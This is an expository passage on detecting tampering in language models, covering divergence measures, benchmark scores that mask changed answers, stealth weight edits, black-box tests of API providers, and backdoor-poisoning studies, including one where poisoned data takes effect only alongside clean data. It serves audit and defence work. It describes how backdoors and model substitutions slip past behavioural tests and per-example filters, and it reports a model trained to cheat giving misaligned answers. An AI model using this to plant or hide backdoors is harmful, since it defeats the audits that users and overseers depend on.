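Tampering with a language model raises the separate problem of measuring the change in its behaviour. An image classifier gives one answer per image, but a language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so even an untouched model can answer the same prompt in two different ways. The behavioural bound δ therefore has to be based on a comparison of probabilities or of many sampled answers.

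The most direct method feeds the original and the altered model the same reference prompts and computes the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities. For a whole answer, the divergences add up:

divergence for the answer = sum over positions of the average divergence at that position

A per-token divergence, averaged over texts that the original model would write, is of little use for judging stealth unless the length of the answers is known. If the divergence is 0.002 nats per token, a test with 3% false alarms could catch at most about 4% of alterations from a single token. Over a 500-token answer, the divergence adds up to 1 nat and the limit rises to about 69%.

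Divergence can also be related to how often a model's choices change. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites a result by Almeida Felicio, who found that the share of changed answers was close to the average total variation distance for 19 compressed language models, whose weights are stored less precisely to save memory. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines the same link in 802 compressed or perturbed configurations. Two further tests, planned in advance, confirmed the relation it found, although two newly added models did not follow it on computer code.

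### The same score with different answers

Benchmark scores are much easier to obtain than divergences, and papers on poisoned language models usually report them. Suppose a model answers five questions before and after somebody alters it:

| Question | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Canberra ✓ | Sydney ✗ |
| 7 × 8 | 54 ✗ | 56 ✓ |
| Author of *Emma* | Jane Austen ✓ | Jane Austen ✓ |
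| Chemical symbol for gold | Au ✓ | Au ✓ |
| Largest planet | Saturn ✗ | Neptune ✗ |

Both models score 3 out of 5, but three of the five answers changed. Comparing only which questions each model got right would reveal two of the changes and miss the last one, where one wrong answer replaced another.

Compression often changes a language model's answers with little effect on its accuracy, even when no one has attacked the model. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that compression typically changed accuracy by no more than 2% but changed at least 5% of the answers, and up to 13.6% in some cases. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two models had identical scores in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

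Singh also distinguishes failing to find a difference from showing that any difference is small. The second requires a margin m, declared in advance, and enough questions. If two models differ in correctness on a share p of the questions, and their true accuracies are equal, a standard equivalence test with an 80% chance of success needs about

6.18 × p / m²

questions. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of the same model scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 maths problems but differed in correctness on 17.66% of them. Showing that they are equivalent to within 2 points would take about 2,730 problems, and within 1 point about four times as many. Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had declared a margin.

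Scores also depend on the rule used to extract the final answer from a model's text. In a small side study, Singh changed only this rule, and accuracy on the maths problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same outputs.

### Edits meant for one prompt

Model editing changes a particular response, such as an outdated fact, without retraining the whole model. Developers check for side effects with locality tests, which compare the model's answers to unrelated prompts before and after the edit. For example, after editing a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, a tester might ask it where the Louvre is. A locality test is a behavioural bound with a reference set of prompts and, like other such bounds, it covers only the inputs that somebody thought to include.

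*Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) extends the work of Tyukin and colleagues from image classifiers to text. It defines a stealth edit as a change to the weights that makes the model give a chosen response to one prompt without changing its responses to others, and a stealth attack as such an edit made secretly by an adversary. The edit includes a detector meant to switch on only for the chosen prompt.

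Their guarantee concerns the chance that another prompt switches it on. Inside the model, each prompt becomes a point in a space with many dimensions. Let q be the probability that two randomly drawn prompts land so close together, in a precise sense, that a flat boundary of the required kind can't separate them. Sutton and colleagues define the intrinsic dimension as

n = −1 − log₂ q

and prove that a random prompt activates the detector with probability at most

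2^(−(1 + n)/2)

Substituting the first formula into the second shows that this bound equals √q, so if pairs of prompts are rarely close together, prompts are rarely close to the trigger either.

| Intrinsic dimension, n | Chance that one prompt activates the edit, at most | Chance that any of 10,000 prompts does, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 45 | No guarantee |
| 20 | 1 in 1,448 | No guarantee |
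| 30 | 1 in 46,000 | 22% |
| 40 | 1 in 1.5 million | 0.7% |

A second theorem covers an attacker who draws the trigger at random, such as by adding random typing errors to a prompt. The same bound holds for any fixed test prompt, with n measured on the possible triggers. As with the image classifiers, choosing test inputs carefully doesn't help.

The guarantee is weak in some layers, because the intrinsic dimension is usually far lower than the number of coordinates the model uses and varies from layer to layer. In experiments on three language models, almost no other prompt in the test data activated the detector when the edit was in a middle or late layer. The guarantee also covers only the detector. An edit that overwrites an existing neuron removes that neuron's original function, and Sutton and colleagues traced much of the remaining change in the models' text to this loss.

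Such attacks change the model's weights, so an owner with a trusted copy can detect them by comparing hashes. Sutton and colleagues call the attacks undetectable, which can only refer to testing with prompts.

### Testing whether two models behave alike

Many customers can send prompts to a company's server and read the replies but cannot see the model's weights, so they have to trust the company's claim about which model wrote the text. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a two-sample test of this claim, which compares answers from the server with answers from a trusted copy of the model.

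One test for changes in a language model's behaviour uses the maximum mean discrepancy, with a similarity score that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The score is crude, since "The cat sat down" and "Then the cat sat down" match at no position, but it works well over many samples. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed or watermarked models, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

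Checking only the most likely answer would miss some of these changes, because probabilities can shift without changing that answer. Comparing accuracy can also miss them when both models do badly, because the models can fail in different ways. In one comparison, both versions failed nearly all the programming tasks, but one wrote faulty code and the other wrote gibberish.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 failed. The test can't distinguish an attack from an innocent cause, such as compression or a different software setting.

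In an experiment more relevant to attackers, Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on programming examples and tested it on unrelated passages from Wikipedia. After a single pass through the examples, the test detected the change more than half the time. Ordinary retraining evidently affects behaviour well beyond its subject, so an attacker who poisons a model by retraining it can't assume that its other answers will stay the same. However, a customer who expects the model to be retrained will also expect those answers to change.

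Later tests are cheaper or handle less cooperative providers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a provider who answers only some requests with another model and might treat suspicious-looking test prompts differently, so the test's prompts have to resemble ordinary traffic. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use the probabilities that some services report alongside the text. They could detect a single step of retraining from one token of output per request, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, do not need those probabilities. They look for prompts on which two tokens tie as the most likely output, since even a slight change to the model can break the tie.

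Such sensitive tests can also flag honest providers, who choose how randomly the model picks its tokens, discourage repetition or add their own instructions, often without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) calibrated several tests to tolerate all these choices. After this calibration, the tests from 2024 and 2025 detected nothing in the main comparisons, in which a provider secretly passed 10% of 200 requests to another model. The company's own test first adjusts for the overall randomness of the answers, then counts the answers that still look very unlikely under the advertised model. It detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, with at most 6.9% false alarms on 26 honest services. In one of the other settings, it never detected the substitution of an older release of the same model, even with 400 requests.

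Passing such a test is weak evidence that a model is clean. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao's test to unofficial resellers of well-known models, and warns that a pass doesn't certify faithful service because the test covers only the sampled prompts. A test of 200 requests would include about 20 swapped responses from a provider who swaps models on 10% of requests, but it would miss a backdoor whose trigger doesn't occur in any of them.

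### What poisoning studies measured without the trigger

Souly and colleagues trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that included poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to plant the backdoor at every size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

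In a second set of experiments, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. The researchers measured attack success rate, clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy. Poisoning did not reduce clean accuracy, the share of ordinary prompts on which the model did not switch. Near-trigger accuracy, measured on phrases that resembled the trigger, fell somewhat just after the poisoning and recovered with further clean training. Near-trigger accuracy is the more demanding test, but an inspector can't compute it without knowing the trigger.

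Souly and colleagues also ran one poisoned model through eight standard benchmarks. Its scores were all within one percentage point of the clean model's. The largest gap was on a logic test, where the clean model scored 23.0% and the poisoned one 22.0%. The clean model's published score on that test was 21.5%, so repeating the test changed the score more than the backdoor did. They report only scores, not individual answers, so the share of questions the two models answer differently could be much higher than the gaps in their scores.

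A third experiment retrained an existing assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. Here the verdict depends on the reference model:

| Test, 100 questions each | Original | Retrained, no poison | Retrained, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy, correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC Challenge, correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA, correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

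On the first test, the poisoned model scored 20 points lower than the original but 25 points higher than a model retrained on clean data. It also refused far more harmless requests than the original. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the lower scores to the answer format, because the retrained models had trouble replying with a single letter. An inspector who had the original would have reason to ask about these changes, but none of them points specifically to poisoning. The poisoned model's refusal rate was ten points higher than that of the cleanly retrained model, but this difference could be chance, since its standard error is nearly seven points if we treat the two results as independent.

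In these experiments, the amount of clean data made little difference. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where the poison works only when mixed with clean data. They told a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for users named Michael. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, which the model had written for other users without the instruction, the copy answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and 0% of prompts that mentioned another name or none.

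Extra training time doesn't explain the result, because training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model has to decide whether the German goes with the task or with the name. In the poisoned lists the two always occur together, and the clean lists show that the task alone isn't responsible. Their simple statistical model puts the share of the behaviour that gets through at

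1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c reflect how strongly training resists linking German to the task and to the name. With their illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned lists alone and 76% after adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones. They didn't derive those values from the model, so the match with 72% is no confirmation. The formula also can't explain why another model learned the behaviour from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean ones.

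The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour, though it was smaller. In the poisoned examples, a model cheated on tasks under an instruction that invited cheating, and in the clean examples it answered normally under a normal instruction. When 20% of the examples were poisoned, the trained model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 15.7% of general questions under the first instruction and 4.5% under the second. When it was trained on the poisoned examples alone, the rate under the first instruction was 6.7%. These figures come from the point in each training run where the rate under the first instruction was highest, so they somewhat overstate the effect.

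The low rates without the trigger show that the unwanted behaviour stayed hidden, but they do not show that the model was otherwise unchanged. A model that never answers Alice in German may still answer her differently from before, and Gao's experiment with programming examples suggests that it would. Filters that check training examples one at a time can also miss harm that depends on the rest of the data.

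Someone who has a model's weights from before and after retraining can search them for a backdoor. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) had a program list the tokens that retraining had affected most, then gave a language model the list and a description of the retraining's purpose. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones without running any text through them. All the models were versions of one very small model, and the backdoors were all of the same kind, which redirected web requests in generated code. When the description permitted that change, the language model flagged at most one of the 47. Bulut did not test the check against an attacker who knew about it.
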